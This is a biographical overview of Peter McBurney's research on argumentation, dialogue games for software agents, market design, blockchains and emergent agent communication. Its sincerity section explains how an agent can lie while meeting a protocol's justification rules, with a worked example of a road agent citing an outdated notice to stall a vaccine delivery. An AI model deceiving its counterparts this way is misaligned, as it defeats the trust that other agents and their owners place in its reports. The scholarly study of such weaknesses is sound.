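# Peter McBurney: career and research in multi-agent systems, argumentation and machine deception

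## From statistics and telecommunications to artificial intelligence, 1979 to 2000

Peter McBurney is a computer scientist who studies how programs argue, negotiate and reach decisions with one another. He is Professor of Computer Science at King's College London and, according to the college's profile page, *Peter McBurney*, a former head of its Department of Informatics. Much of his research concerns the rules for what a program may say in these exchanges and what reasons it must then give the others. His early systems assumed that participants would argue in good faith, but since 2018 he has also co-written papers on programs that deceive.

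A *software agent* is a program that pursues goals and chooses its own actions in an environment it shares with others. Several agents that cooperate, compete or communicate form a *multi-agent system*. For example, a patient's phone might run an agent that books appointments, while a dental clinic runs one that fills its diary. The clinic's agent offers Tuesday at four. The patient's agent refuses because the patient works until five, and the clinic's agent replies that the clinic is open until seven on Tuesdays, so six o'clock would work. If the patient's agent had only said no, or rated the offer two out of ten, the clinic's agent could not have known that a later time would solve the problem. *Computational argumentation* is the study of how programs can build, exchange and weigh such arguments for and against a claim or action.

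McBurney came to artificial intelligence from statistics, and fairly late. *Peter John McBurney*, a profile by Norton Rose Fulbright, the law firm for which he later consulted, lists a first degree in mathematical statistics and pure mathematics, for which the Australian National University in Canberra gave him a university medal, and a doctorate in artificial intelligence from the University of Liverpool, but dates neither. The earliest date is 1979, which his own list, *Publications of Peter McBurney*, gives for his 126-page honours dissertation, *Adaptive Estimators of Location*.

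An estimator of location is a rule for estimating the centre of a population from a sample. The average is the usual choice, but a single extreme value can change it greatly. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, while the median, the middle value, is 3. However, the median wastes information when the data are well behaved. An adaptive estimator uses the sample itself to choose the rule, or mixture of rules, that suits the data. McBurney also lists a 1981 talk in Botswana on the robustness of one family of estimators, meaning how well they perform when the data violate the usual assumptions, so this work continued for at least two more years.

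McBurney's work soon became more applied. In 1980 he and three co-authors wrote a report, published by the Australian Bureau of Statistics, on building an index of socio-economic status from the 1976 census and using it to measure disadvantage. In 1988 he published a study of the demand for labour in formal employment in Zimbabwe and a "preliminary sounding" of the ethical concerns of the country's managers.

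A third publication from 1988, a short piece in *Current Anthropology*, was about the problem of transferring statistical techniques from one culture to another, using the Kish Grid as an example. The statistician Leslie Kish devised the grid in the 1940s for household surveys. If interviewers question whoever opens the door, their sample will include too many people who tend to be at home. With the grid, the interviewer instead lists the adults of the household in a fixed order, usually by sex and age, and consults a table assigned to that address in advance, so that chance determines the respondent rather than the interviewer. For a household with three adults, the table at one address might select the second person on the list, while the table next door might select the first.

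Such a method might not work everywhere, because it assumes that everyone agrees on who belongs to the household and that whoever answers the door will list the others for a stranger. Where a worker keeps a room in town and a family home in the country, the list is doubtful, and so are any probabilities calculated from it.

McBurney's first listed work on artificial intelligence is a 1987 working paper, written with David Midgley for the Australian Graduate School of Management, on expert systems in export marketing strategy. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and applies it to new cases. McBurney then worked on telecommunications for about a decade. For BIS Shrapnel, a Sydney research firm, he wrote a four-volume study of mobile communications in Australia (1989) and co-wrote reports for the Australian government on mobile satellites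 and the avionics market. For Redwing Consulting, he co-wrote reports on the resale of cellular airtime (1993) and the marketing of mobile services (1996), and wrote a report on software that supports marketing decisions in telecommunications firms (1996).

These titles show what McBurney wrote in the 1980s and 1990s, and for whom, but not what jobs he held or when. A publisher may employ an author, commission one, or print a joint report, and neither King's nor the law firm lists any posts for the years between his two degrees.

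The record is clearer from 1999, the date of McBurney's first papers with Simon Parsons, a computer scientist who became his most frequent co-author. In the acknowledgements to their first argumentation paper, *Truth or Consequences*, McBurney and Parsons (1999) said they did the work at Queen Mary and Westfield College, London, and thanked a British research council for a grant and a studentship. The title page already gave their address as Liverpool. The studentship was presumably McBurney's, since Parsons's *Biography and CV* lists him as a Reader, a senior post, at Liverpool until the end of 2001.

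### Why arguments as well as probabilities

The standard way to choose under risk is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and take the action with the best total. A computer does this easily once it has the numbers. McBurney and Parsons argued that in most real disputes people find it hard to estimate the numbers and harder to agree on them. They used the example of the claim that a chemical causes cancer in people. The Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London had already pioneered the use of argumentation in intelligent systems and built programs that predict a chemical's cancer risk from its structure.

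The most common evidence for such a claim is a bioassay, an experiment on live animals. Experimenters give groups of animals two or three doses of the chemical, give a control group none, and compare how many in each group develop tumours. McBurney and Parsons counted twelve separate inferences between that result and a claim about people. The inference from animals to humans is shaky. Formaldehyde caused nasal cancers in rats but not in mice, and studies of exposed workers found no significant rise in those cancers. Another inference is from the large doses that a small experiment needs to the small doses people encounter. For aflatoxin, a poison found in mouldy peanuts, two theoretically respectable models of this step gave risks that differed by a factor of 40,000. Other steps extend the result from inbred laboratory animals to a genetically varied population, from a pure substance to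 the mixtures people encounter, and from a few heavy doses to a lifetime of light ones. Someone must also decide whether to scale the dose by body weight, skin area or the size of the affected organ.

Only one of the twelve steps, from the sampled animals to their population, is strictly statistical inference. Statistics cannot guarantee that step, but it can limit the chance of error if the sample was random or the departure from randomness is known. (The Kish Grid is designed to meet this condition within a household.) The other eleven steps had no such limit, so a 95% confidence level applies only to this one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the twelve steps held independently with probability 0.95. The probability that all twelve held would be 0.95¹², or about 0.54.

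McBurney and Parsons conceded that working toxicologists might find the list pedantic and call most of its entries assumptions made to get a usable result. They replied that a program can reason only about steps that someone has written down. The reply holds for people too, because public arguments over chemicals are often about whether one of these steps is allowed. A later version of the work, *Dialectical Argumentation for Reasoning about Chemical Carcinogenicity*, numbered the twelve steps as rules of inference, so that a participant in a debate could accept the rat data and still reject the rule that leads from rats to people.

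McBurney and Parsons (2000) also objected, in *Risk Agoras: Using Dialectical Argumentation to Debate Risk*, that the usual conventions for testing hypotheses ignore the consequences of mistakes. These conventions grew out of agricultural experiments after the First World War. A regulator who passes a harmful chemical may injure millions of people, while one who bans a harmless chemical costs its maker money and may also deny relief to patients who needed it. How much evidence is enough depends on how one weighs these outcomes, and a significance test can't determine that weighting.

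McBurney and Parsons wanted error limits for the other eleven steps as well, so they were not arguing against probability. Their system accepted numerical probabilities wherever people had them and used arguments for the steps where they had none.

### The Risk Agora

McBurney and Parsons fully defined the system, named after the Greek word for a meeting place, in a 2000 conference paper, *Risk Agoras: Dialectical Argumentation for Scientific Reasoning*. The system is a set of rules for a debate about one chemical. An argument for a claim θ is a triple (G, R, θ), where G is the ordered list of premises and intermediate conclusions, and R is the list of inference rules that lead from each to the next. Participants may assert a claim, question someone else's, contest a premise or a rule of inference, or narrow or retract a claim. Anyone who asserts a claim must produce an argument for it on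 request. Each participant has a *commitment store*, a public record of the claims that participant currently endorses and how strongly.

The rules come largely from philosophy. Jürgen Habermas had proposed conditions for fair debate on moral questions, among them that "Everyone is allowed to question any assertion whatever", and the legal philosopher Robert Alexy had worked them into a fuller list. From Marcello Pera, a philosopher of science, McBurney and Parsons took the idea of science as a conversation among an investigator, a sceptical community and Nature, whose answers always reach us through the community's interpretation. So Nature has a commitment store too, which the system fills in from the state of the debate. Each claim receives the highest label whose condition it meets:

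| Label | Condition |
|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has given an argument for the claim |
| Supported | Somebody has given an argument for it |
| Plausible | The argument is consistent: its premises do not conflict |
| Probable | It is consistent, and nobody has given a rebuttal, an argument for the opposite claim |
| Confirmed | There is no rebuttal, and nobody has undercut the argument by arguing against one of its premises |
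| Certain | The claim is true by logic alone |

The paper includes an invented debate over whether a chemical X causes cancer in humans. Both the claim and its denial start as Open. The first participant asserts the claim and, when questioned, cites a bioassay in which X gave rats cancer, together with the rule that what causes cancer in an animal species causes it in people. Nobody has answered this argument yet, so the claim moves directly to Confirmed. A second participant then argues that X does not cause cancer in humans, because the human body produces it naturally and natural body chemicals do not cause cancer. Each side now has a consistent argument and faces a rebuttal, so both claims become Plausible. Another participant replies that rats also produce X naturally and it gave them cancer, so the second participant's premise about natural chemicals is false.

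At this point most listeners would think the first participant was winning, but the labels do not change. The rules count a rebuttal once anybody has offered it, whether or not it survives, so a badly damaged argument still keeps down the label of the claim it opposes. A second or third independent argument does not raise a claim's label either, although McBurney and Parsons had written in 1999 that more independent arguments make a stronger case. The early jump to Confirmed shows a related weakness, since a claim can receive that label simply because no one has objected yet.

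McBurney and Parsons would have accepted part of this. Following the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, they held that science has no universal standard for judging theories, and they meant Confirmed to stand for "currently accepted", always open to revision. They also noted that a community could set Nature's labels differently, for example by taking the most cautious participant's rating or by voting. Still, the labels are better read as showing who has answered whom than as measuring risk. In the example, they usefully show that the dispute depends on whether natural body chemicals can cause cancer, which a laboratory could investigate.

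*Intelligent Systems to Support Deliberative Democracy in Environmental Regulation*, a companion paper by McBurney and Parsons, extended the scheme from scientific claims to rule-making. Participants could now state what they valued, and a regulator could issue orders that nobody inside the debate could contest. Others can test a factual claim against the world, but they can challenge a stated preference only by doubting the speaker's sincerity. The Agora's rules could make participants give reasons and stop them from contradicting themselves, but could not detect a participant who argued consistently but insincerely.

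The 2000 conference paper reported no running program and no trial with toxicologists. The system was expected to represent debates after the fact, not to host them live, but the paper also suggested that the same rules could govern deliberation between independent software agents.

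## Liverpool: rules for conversations between software agents, 2001 to 2011

McBurney completed his doctoral thesis, *Rational interaction*, at the University of Liverpool in 2002, during the years when he and Parsons moved from studying debates between people to studying conversations between programs. Parsons lists McBurney among the research students who finished under his supervision and names no co-supervisor. Parsons spent 2002 at American universities, but the two kept writing together.

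McBurney stayed in Liverpool's Department of Computer Science and still gave it as his address in 2009. King's College London lists six doctoral students he supervised at Liverpool, most of them jointly, who graduated between 2006 and 2010. Neither that list nor his publications page gives his Liverpool job titles or their dates.

Michael Wooldridge, a leading researcher on multi-agent systems, headed the department from 2001 to 2005, according to Large Agent Collider's profile *Michael Wooldridge*. He worked with McBurney and Parsons on how to judge the rules of agent conversations, and with McBurney on how agents form coalitions. From 2004 to 2006 the three shared a European grant to build a software platform for argumentation.

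### The parts of a dialogue game

General-purpose languages for agents allow a program so many possible utterances at every turn that the number of possible conversations soon becomes unmanageable. McBurney and Parsons instead used *dialogue games*, sets of rules that specify which utterances are allowed, when, and what each commits the speaker to. Philosophers have studied such games since Aristotle, and Charles Hamblin revived them around 1970 to analyse fallacies. Unlike the games studied in economics, dialogue games have no payoffs and often no winner.

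Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons divided the rules into five kinds in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (2001). The table applies them to the two agents booking a dental appointment.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | In the booking example |
|---|---|---|
| Commencement | How a conversation starts | The patient's agent asks for an appointment and the clinic's agent replies |
| Locution | Which types of utterance exist | Offer, accept, refuse, ask why, give a reason |
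| Combination | When an agent may or must use each type | The clinic's agent may ask why only after a refusal, and the patient's agent must then give a reason |
| Commitment | What a speaker takes on by speaking | An offer of Tuesday at six obliges the clinic to honour that time if the patient accepts |
| Termination | When the conversation ends, and with what result | An acceptance ends it with a booking |

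A *locution* is a type of utterance, so "offer" is one locution whatever times and dates it contains. The same set of locutions can be used for dentists, hotels or haircuts. Combination and commitment rules often work together. For example, a game may forbid an agent to contradict an earlier assertion without first retracting it. Other agents can enforce this rule only if they can see what the agent has asserted, so each agent has a public commitment store, as participants did in the Risk Agora.

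In *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*, McBurney and Parsons (2009) added rules for who speaks next and for what happens when commitments conflict. The rules for conflicting commitments matter most when one conversation takes place inside another. If a buyer's agent pauses haggling to ask whether a car has had an accident, the designer must decide whether commitments from the inner conversation override those from the outer one.

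### How two agents deliberate

Two argumentation theorists, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe, had sorted human dialogues into six types. In a persuasion, one party tries to get another to accept a claim. In a negotiation, the parties divide something scarce. In a deliberation, they decide together what to do, and nobody starts with a fixed answer to defend. The other three are seeking information from someone who has it, inquiring jointly into an open question, and quarrelling. By 2001 researchers had formal models of persuasion, negotiation and information-seeking, but not of deliberation. The closest was TRAINS, a computer assistant for a rail-freight scheduler, but its designers assumed that the human and the machine would each start with their own plan.

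David Hitchcock, a philosopher at McMaster University in Canada, joined McBurney and Parsons to fill this gap. Their model has eight stages: Open, Inform, Propose, Consider, Revise, Recommend, Confirm and Close. Suppose a clinic needs vaccine from a depot. One agent manages the depot's vehicles and another monitors the roads. The depot agent opens the dialogue by asking how to get the vaccine to the clinic, and the road agent joins. In the Inform stage they state a goal (delivery by six o'clock), a constraint (the vaccine must stay cold) and a relevant fact (the bridge on the usual route is closed). They can also name the perspectives from which they will judge proposals, such as cost.

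In the Propose stage, the depot agent suggests waiting until the bridge reopens tomorrow. The road agent suggests the valley road, which is open but takes three hours. It can suggest this route without knowing whether the vaccine would survive the trip, because *propose* is a weaker locution than *assert*. An assertion goes into the speaker's commitment store. Any other agent may then ask for a justification, and the speaker must retract the claim or defend it in a persuasion dialogue inside the deliberation.

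Next, in the Consider stage, the depot agent asserts that waiting would miss the goal and that the valley road would break the constraint, because the depot's cool boxes last only two hours. Either agent may now state a preference between the two options, but only because each has been evaluated. Without that rule, an agent could state a preference without giving the other any reasons to contest.

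After the second objection, the depot agent recalls that it has a refrigerated van, and in the Revise stage it proposes sending that van by the valley road. Hitchcock and colleagues took this move from the philosopher Harald Wohlrapp, who held that a good response to an objection is often to change the proposal. Their example was a law permitting euthanasia. If critics fear that malicious relatives will abuse it, supporters can require that the patient be of sound mind and have consented beforehand.

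The depot agent then moves that they adopt the revised plan, and the road agent asserts its agreement, which completes the Recommend stage. In the Confirm stage, both agents assert the plan again. The dialogue closes when either agent withdraws, because a dialogue needs at least two participants.

Hitchcock and colleagues kept the second round of agreement, although it looks redundant for two agents. One reason was that some groups will want to vote instead of requiring unanimity, and someone must then announce the result. They also thought that agreeing twice would commit participants more firmly to the decision, which is plausible for people but less so for software.

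Neither agent could have argued for the final plan alone, because the depot agent did not know that the valley road was open and the road agent did not know about the refrigerated van. Designers commonly required agents to say only what they could already support with an acceptable argument. Under that requirement, the road agent would never have mentioned the valley road, and the vaccine would have been delayed a day. This is a strong reason to give deliberation its own rules.

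The Inform stage must come before Propose, and Propose before any comment or decision, but agents can return to earlier stages as often as they like. In an example from Hitchcock and colleagues, three agents discuss the possible health risks of mobile phones. One proposes banning sales and another doing nothing. After hearing that a ban would carry the lowest risk but a high cost, the first agent suggests limiting use. The third agent then returns the dialogue to the Inform stage by introducing feasibility as a new perspective, and judges the limit impractical.

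The example ends before any agent makes a recommendation. The agents would still have to make the hard decision of how much economic cost to accept for a lower risk. The rules gave them no way to argue about how important a perspective is, and Hitchcock and colleagues left that for future work.

The rules also don't specify which of its permitted utterances an agent should choose. Hitchcock and colleagues listed seven mechanisms that each agent would need to make that choice, including one for recognising that a decision is necessary, one for finding and assessing possible actions and one for revising proposals. They stated as a formal proposition that agents with these mechanisms could deliberate automatically, and called the proof straightforward. The proof is straightforward only because it assumes that the mechanisms already carry out most of the reasoning.

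McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons published the full version in 2007 as *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, which presented the model as the first formal framework for such dialogues. A reader's online outline of the article, *39, The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2008), gives the same eight stages and one new locution, *reject*.

*Towards a Richer Model of Deliberation Dialogue* later pointed out that circumstances can change quickly during deliberation, and proposed an extension to deal with this. Under the 2001 rules, if the valley road floods during the Consider stage, the road agent can report it and the depot agent can revise the plan. But if it floods just after both agents have confirmed, the dialogue must close, and they can discuss the problem only by opening a new one.

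### Which objections to raise

The eight stages include a place for objections to a proposal but no guidance on which objections are worth looking for. McBurney worked on that question with Trevor Bench-Capon, a Liverpool researcher in artificial intelligence and law, and Katie Atkinson, a doctoral student he and Bench-Capon supervised. *Abstracts of Recent PhDs* (2007) dates Atkinson's thesis to 2005, while King's gives 2006.

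In *Computational Representation of Persuasive Argument*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney treated an argument for an action as a presumption, a reason to act that stands until someone successfully challenges it. They extended Walton's account, which paired common patterns of argument with critical questions that test them. In the vaccine case, an agent could ask whether the van would arrive by six, whether a cheaper option would do as well, or whether sending the van would leave a hospital without one. A program with the list of questions can search for weaknesses systematically.

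Atkinson and colleagues based a dialogue game called PARMA on this theory. Atkinson's thesis developed the theory for agents that reason from beliefs, desires and intentions, and applied it to examples from law, medicine and politics. In *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney classified letters between citizens and politicians by type of dialogue. The group's later system, PARMENIDES, was meant to help the public debate policy.

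### The sincerity problem

All of these games depend on agents telling each other things, and designers disagreed about what that involves. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, had published a widely known language with 22 locutions. One of them, *inform*, lets agent A tell agent B a statement only if A believes it, A intends B to believe it, and A thinks that B has no view on it yet. The first requirement, that an agent believe what it asserts, is called a *sincerity condition*.

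If every agent met this condition, B could at least trust that A meant what it said. But B cannot check whether A meets it, because A's beliefs are inside A's program, which may belong to a competitor. McBurney and Parsons argued that even inspecting the program might not be enough, because a clever enough agent could simulate whatever internal state the inspector hoped to find. They also doubted that enforced sincerity was always desirable. The third requirement, they noted, would prevent an agent from using *inform* for something as ordinary as proving its identity with a password that the other side already knows.

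They therefore distinguished private rules, which refer to an agent's internal state, from public rules, which refer only to what every participant can observe. Whether the road agent believes that the valley road is open is private, but a simple program could check the public transcript to see whether the agent has asserted this, been challenged and given a reason. Hamblin had already separated commitments from beliefs in this way, calling the commitment store "a kind of persona of beliefs", which need not match what the speaker thinks.

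McBurney and Parsons applied the idea in a protocol called Fatio, which adds five locutions to FIPA's 22: *assert*, *question*, *challenge*, *justify* and *retract*. An agent that asserts something takes on a public obligation to justify it, and must reply at once with an argument if another agent questions or challenges the assertion. A challenger also takes on an obligation to explain why it does not accept the claim, so an agent that challenges everything creates more work for itself.

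McBurney and Parsons also defined Fatio's assertions by agents' private mental states, to keep it compatible with FIPA's language. In the conditions below, B means "believes", D means "desires", i is the speaker, j is a listener and φ is the statement. FIPA's sincerity condition is Bᵢφ, meaning that the speaker believes the statement. Fatio's condition for *assert* is DᵢBⱼBᵢφ, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe that the speaker believes it. An honest agent will normally satisfy this condition, and so will a liar.

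So Fatio lets agents hold one another to what they have said, but gives them no way to check whether they meant it. Suppose the road agent's owner runs a rival delivery firm. The agent asserts that the valley road is closed and, when challenged, produces last week's closure notice, knowing that the road has since reopened. It has justified its claim as the protocol requires and its commitments are consistent, but the vaccine stays in the depot. If the depot agent has no other source of information about the roads, it will see nothing wrong in the transcript.

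Public commitments still make deception harder. A lying agent that has to give reasons must invent more, and others can test each reason. The record also lets a victim show later what the agent said, which matters if the two will deal with each other again or if someone can impose a penalty. These protections work best when evidence eventually turns up, and they do little against a lie that succeeds once and nobody can disprove.

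The deliberation model had a related difficulty. Hitchcock and colleagues wrote that if agents are unwilling to share information or preferences, their discussion is a negotiation rather than a deliberation. That definition is reasonable, but one agent cannot see whether another is willing to share. The depot agent could follow the deliberation rules in good faith while the road agent treated the same conversation as a contest. By 2009, nine years before McBurney's first paper on deceptive agents, he and Parsons had stated explicitly that participants may hide their goals, and that some enter a negotiation only to delay an agreement or gather information.

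In 2002 McBurney, Parsons and Wooldridge proposed thirteen desirable properties for argumentation protocols. They assessed several dialogue games and FIPA's language against these properties and found that all of the games and the language fell short to some extent.

### Roadmaps and the CAT tournament

In 2003, McBurney, Chris Preist and Michael Luck, later a colleague at King's, wrote a 94-page roadmap for the future of agent-based computing. They wrote it for AgentLink, a European network of researchers in the area. Luck and McBurney wrote a second roadmap in 2005 with Steven Willmott and Onn Shehory. They also studied how agent technology was spreading into industry, and a paper on commercial applications, written with five others, won a prize at the field's main conference in 2006.

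Meanwhile, McBurney and Parsons had begun to study how to design rules for markets, where programs with different interests also exchange messages. From 2002 they worked with Elizabeth Sklar and Steve Phelps, a doctoral student, on evolving auction rules by computer, through repeated variation and selection, instead of writing them by hand.

This interest led to a tournament called CAT, which reversed both the name and the arrangement of the established Trading Agent Competition (TAC). In TAC, entrants wrote programs that bought and sold in a market whose rules the organisers had fixed. In CAT, the organisers supplied the buyers and sellers, and each entrant ran a market that competed for their business. Entrants decided which offers to accept, how to match buyers with sellers, how to price each trade and what fees to charge. McBurney founded the tournament and was its GameMaster from 2007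 to 2009, according to King's College London's *Professor Peter McBurney*.

The daily score gave equal weight to three measures: the market's share of all traders, its share of all the competing markets' profits, and the proportion of offers placed with it that led to a trade. A market that had 30% of the traders, made 20% of the profits and matched 70% of its offers would score 0.4 for the day. The measures can conflict, because high fees raise a market's profits for a while, but traders learn which markets have paid them best and move to those.

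A market can score higher on the third measure, success rate, while creating less total gain for traders. Suppose three buyers will pay up to 10, 8 and 5, and three sellers want at least 4, 7 and 9. A market that pairs 10 with 4 and 8 with 7 creates a total gain of 7 but leaves one buyer and one seller without a trade. A market that pairs 10 with 9, 8 with 7 and 5 with 4 completes every offer but creates a gain of only 3. The second market has the higher success rate, but it may lose market share if the traders who could have earned more go elsewhere.

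McBurney lists several papers that followed the first tournament. He worked with Jinzhong Niu, Kai Cai, Parsons and Enrico Gerding to analyse the 2007 entries and learn what makes an auction's rules effective. He then worked with Edward Robinson and Xin Yao to examine how well entries from 2008 and 2009 would generalise, since rules tuned to one set of traders and rivals might do badly against another.

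## King's College London: leadership, editing and wider research, from about 2011

McBurney appears to have moved from Liverpool to King's College London during 2011. In December 2010 he used a Liverpool address to send out the call for papers for ArgMAS, the workshop on argumentation in multi-agent systems (McBurney, 2010). The workshop also listed him at Liverpool as co-chair of its May 2011 meeting. He sent out the next year's call from King's on 29 December 2011 (McBurney, 2011).

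King's had created his new department only about a year earlier, on 1 August 2010, by merging computer science with bioinformatics, robotics and telecommunications, according to Informatics Europe's *Department of Informatics*. That May, *Professorial position at King's College London* (Luck, 2010) had advertised a chair for a researcher in software engineering or multi-agent systems. The description fits McBurney, but nothing confirms that this was the post he took.

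Luck headed the department from 2011 to 2013 (King's College London, *Professor Michael Luck*). McBurney headed it from 2013 to 2017, according to the King's seminar notice *Distributed ledgers as the second great revolution in IT*. King's still listed McBurney as Professor of Computer Science in January 2026.

McBurney is also joint editor-in-chief of *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, an artificial intelligence journal. Cambridge University Press listed Parsons and McBurney, both then at King's, as the journal's contacts. It is unclear when McBurney became joint editor, but in 2011 he, Parsons and Mirko Viroli introduced a special issue marking the journal's first 25 years.

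McBurney, Parsons and Iyad Rahwan edited the volumes of papers from the ArgMAS workshops in Budapest in 2009, Toronto in 2010 and Taipei in 2011, with Nicolas Maudet as a fourth editor of the Budapest volume. The computer science bibliography dblp also lists McBurney among the guest editors of a 2012 special issue on competition between markets, which grew out of the CAT tournament, and a 2016 one on argumentation in multi-agent systems.

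### Cyber weapons and simulated societies

In February 2012 McBurney and Thomas Rid published *Cyber weapons* in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence institute. Malicious code depends on its target more than most weapons do. A bomb damages almost any building it hits, but code that exploits a flaw in one model of industrial controller may do nothing to another model. An attacker who wants to stop a particular factory may have to find out what equipment it uses, and the resulting code may be useless anywhere else.

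A longer project at King's dealt with simulations. Researchers often study a market or a crowd by programming many simple agents and watching what happens, but they then need to establish what the simulation can and cannot do. The strictest method, model checking, examines every state that a system can reach. If a simulation has 100 traders and each can be in ten states, there are 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to examine.

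Benjamin Herd, a doctoral student whom McBurney supervised with Simon Miles and Luck, worked on checking a sample of runs instead. Herd finished in 2015, and McBurney lists papers by the four from 2012 to 2018, including one on a tool called MC2MABS. In this method, the user states a property precisely, such as "the price never falls by more than 10% within a minute". A program then runs the simulation many times with different random numbers, tests the record of each run, and reports the proportion of runs that have the property.

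Statistical theory gives a number of runs that is always enough. For the estimate to be within ε of the true proportion, with a chance of at most δ that it is further out, a standard bound requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.05, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 runs and a margin of one point takes 18,445. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of agents, although each run takes longer with more agents. The method often misses rare events. A crash that happens once in 100,000 runs would show up in only about one in six samples of 18,445 runs.

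The bound also applies only to the inference from the sampled runs to the simulation. It does not establish whether simulated traders behave like real ones, just as a confidence level for a rat experiment did not establish whether the chemical harms people.

Isabel Sassoon's doctoral project, which McBurney co-supervised, combined his two earliest interests by using argumentation to help choose a statistical model. Sassoon finished in 2017, and a prototype followed.

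### Blockchains and false identities

By 2016 McBurney was also writing about distributed ledgers. A distributed ledger is a record that many computers hold in matching copies, without a central owner. A blockchain is a distributed ledger whose entries are stored in a chain of linked blocks. In a King's College London seminar notice, McBurney called these systems the second great revolution in commercial information technology, after the World Wide Web. According to the notice, almost every global enterprise was prototyping, developing or already using a shared data system. This is weaker evidence of adoption than it sounds, because companies can abandon prototypes.

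The notice added that practice had advanced faster than theory, as it often has in computing. One gap in the theory was how to check *smart contracts*, programs that carry out an agreement automatically on a ledger. In 2017 McBurney, Daniele Magazzeni and William Nash published a research agenda for checking them. From 2017 to 2019 McBurney also worked on a publicly funded project on voting over ledgers, which produced a demonstration system for managing shareholders' rights.

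McBurney and Moritz Platt, a doctoral student from 2019, studied the *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many participants. The computers that keep a ledger must agree on which entries to add. If 600 honest participants have one vote each, and joining is free and anonymous, an attacker can open 601 accounts and outvote them.

The attack would also undermine the public commitment stores of the Liverpool dialogue games, because an agent that can change its name after being caught lying has little reason to protect its record.

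The main defence is to tie influence to something costly. Under *proof of work*, a participant's influence depends on how much computing it does. Under *proof of stake*, it depends on how much of the ledger's currency the participant has committed. An attacker with 10% of the stake has 10% of the influence, whether it uses one account or a thousand. The drawback is that the richest participants have the most influence.

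Attempts to correct this can make the attack possible again. Suppose a designer gives each account votes equal to the square root of its stake, so that a stake of 100 coins earns only 10 votes. But an owner who splits those coins among 100 accounts gets 100 votes. To prevent this, the system must link accounts that belong to the same person, which usually requires someone to check identities. That is awkward for a system meant to work without a central authority.

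In 2021, Platt and McBurney published a paper on Sybil attacks against versions of proof of stake that add identity. In 2023, they published a review of blockchain consensus mechanisms, in which they looked for strong resistance to these attacks. They published *Sybil attack vulnerability trilemma* with Daniel Platt in 2024.

McBurney's interest in ledgers was commercial as well as academic. In 2016 McBurney, Nash and three others wrote a 50-page monograph on blockchains, which Norton Rose Fulbright published jointly with a company called Kwori. One co-author, Sean Murphy, has the same name as the person who was the firm's global head of financial technology when it later set up a technology consulting practice. According to The Lawyer's *Norton Rose Fulbright sets up tech consultancy for clients*, McBurney worked as an external consultant to the firm from 2017.

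The firm chose McBurney to lead the new practice. According to The Global Legal Post's *Norton Rose Fulbright in tech practice launch*, the practice would advise clients on redesigning their business processes, assessing proposed ledger platforms, and planning how to use AI and cryptocurrencies. A speaker biography from BCR Publishing lists McBurney as co-head of technology consulting for Europe, the Middle East and Asia, while the firm's own profile lists him as a consultant. Neither is dated, so it is unclear whether he still works there.

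All three accounts describe McBurney as a member of the Academic Advisory Council of the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK. Two add that he advised on using AI and distributed ledgers in regulation. None gives start or end dates for the appointment.

### How agents learn a shared language

The designer of a dialogue game decides what each locution means before any agent uses it. Dylan Cope, a doctoral student of McBurney's from 2019 to 2024, worked on agents that must develop or learn those meanings themselves.

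In the usual experiment, several agents train together on a task and can send one another symbols that mean nothing at first. Training strengthens behaviour that helps the team, and the symbols gradually acquire uses. Getting started is difficult because a speaker gains nothing from sending a signal until a listener responds usefully, and a listener gains nothing from paying attention until the signals carry information.

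In *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication* (2024), Cope and McBurney found that imitating signals agents already understand can help communication to develop, and that agents do learn to imitate them. Suppose agents have learned that a bell means food has arrived at the gate. An agent that sees food there when the bell has failed to ring can imitate the bell, and the others will understand at once. Communication can still fail to develop if the agents settle into a poor habit that no small change would improve. Most research on mimicry had dealt with deceivers who exploit an existing signal, whereas these agents shared a goal.

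Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Learning Translations*, asked how a newcomer could join a successful team that has its own private language and communicate from the first meeting. The team's choice of symbols is arbitrary, so one team may use symbol 3 for "go left" and another symbol 7. The newcomer can study records of the team at work beforehand but is not allowed to practise with it, since a newcomer's mistakes could disrupt the team.

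The simplest method is to imitate the records, but competent agents rarely get into trouble, so the records contain few examples of how to get out of it. An imitator that makes one mistake may reach a situation the records don't cover, and then make more mistakes.

Cope and McBurney instead proposed training the newcomer first in a practice community, where it learns the task and a language of its own. It then uses the records to learn to translate between that language and the team's. They compared the two methods on a grid and in a simple driving task. In both, agents could not see their own destinations and had to rely on one another.

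Translation worked much better than imitation when records were scarce, and better when they covered the task incompletely. It also let an agent learn from manually collected data to communicate with a human so that they could solve a task together. This makes sense because the newcomer needs the records only to learn the team's choice of symbols, which it cannot work out alone.

### Decoding messages from behaviour

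The records in that work included everything the speaker and the listener had seen. In *Decoding Communications with Partial Information*, Cope and McBurney (2025) removed most of this information. Their learner was more like an infant who hears adults discussing things that are out of sight.

In their experiment, a speaker sees a goal on a five-by-five grid and sends a message to a listener, which can see its own position but not the goal. The listener then walks to the goal. The team earns a point when the listener arrives and loses one for every step before that, so both agents score best when the listener takes the shortest route. The learner sees only the message and the moves, and must work out which square the message refers to.

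An observer can learn a good deal from the listener's moves if the listener never wastes one. For example, a listener that goes right twice cannot have started in either of the two right-hand columns, because it would have hit the wall. The table shows how seeing the same message three times could narrow down its meaning.

| Moves after the message | Where the goal could be | Squares that fit every sighting so far |
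|---|---|---|
| Right, right, up | Three right-hand columns, top four rows | 12 |
| Left, up, up | Four left-hand columns, top three rows | 6 |
| Left, left, down | Three left-hand columns, bottom four rows | 2 |

A program can do this by elimination on a small grid, but more complicated settings have too many possible starting points and good routes. Cope and McBurney therefore trained a neural network called a state decoder. It estimates the goal from the message, and the listener's starting square from the message and the moves together. A second network, already trained to walk to a goal, then predicts what a listener in that situation would do. Training adjusts the decoder when the predicted moves differ from the real ones, so the decoder can learn without being given the true goal.

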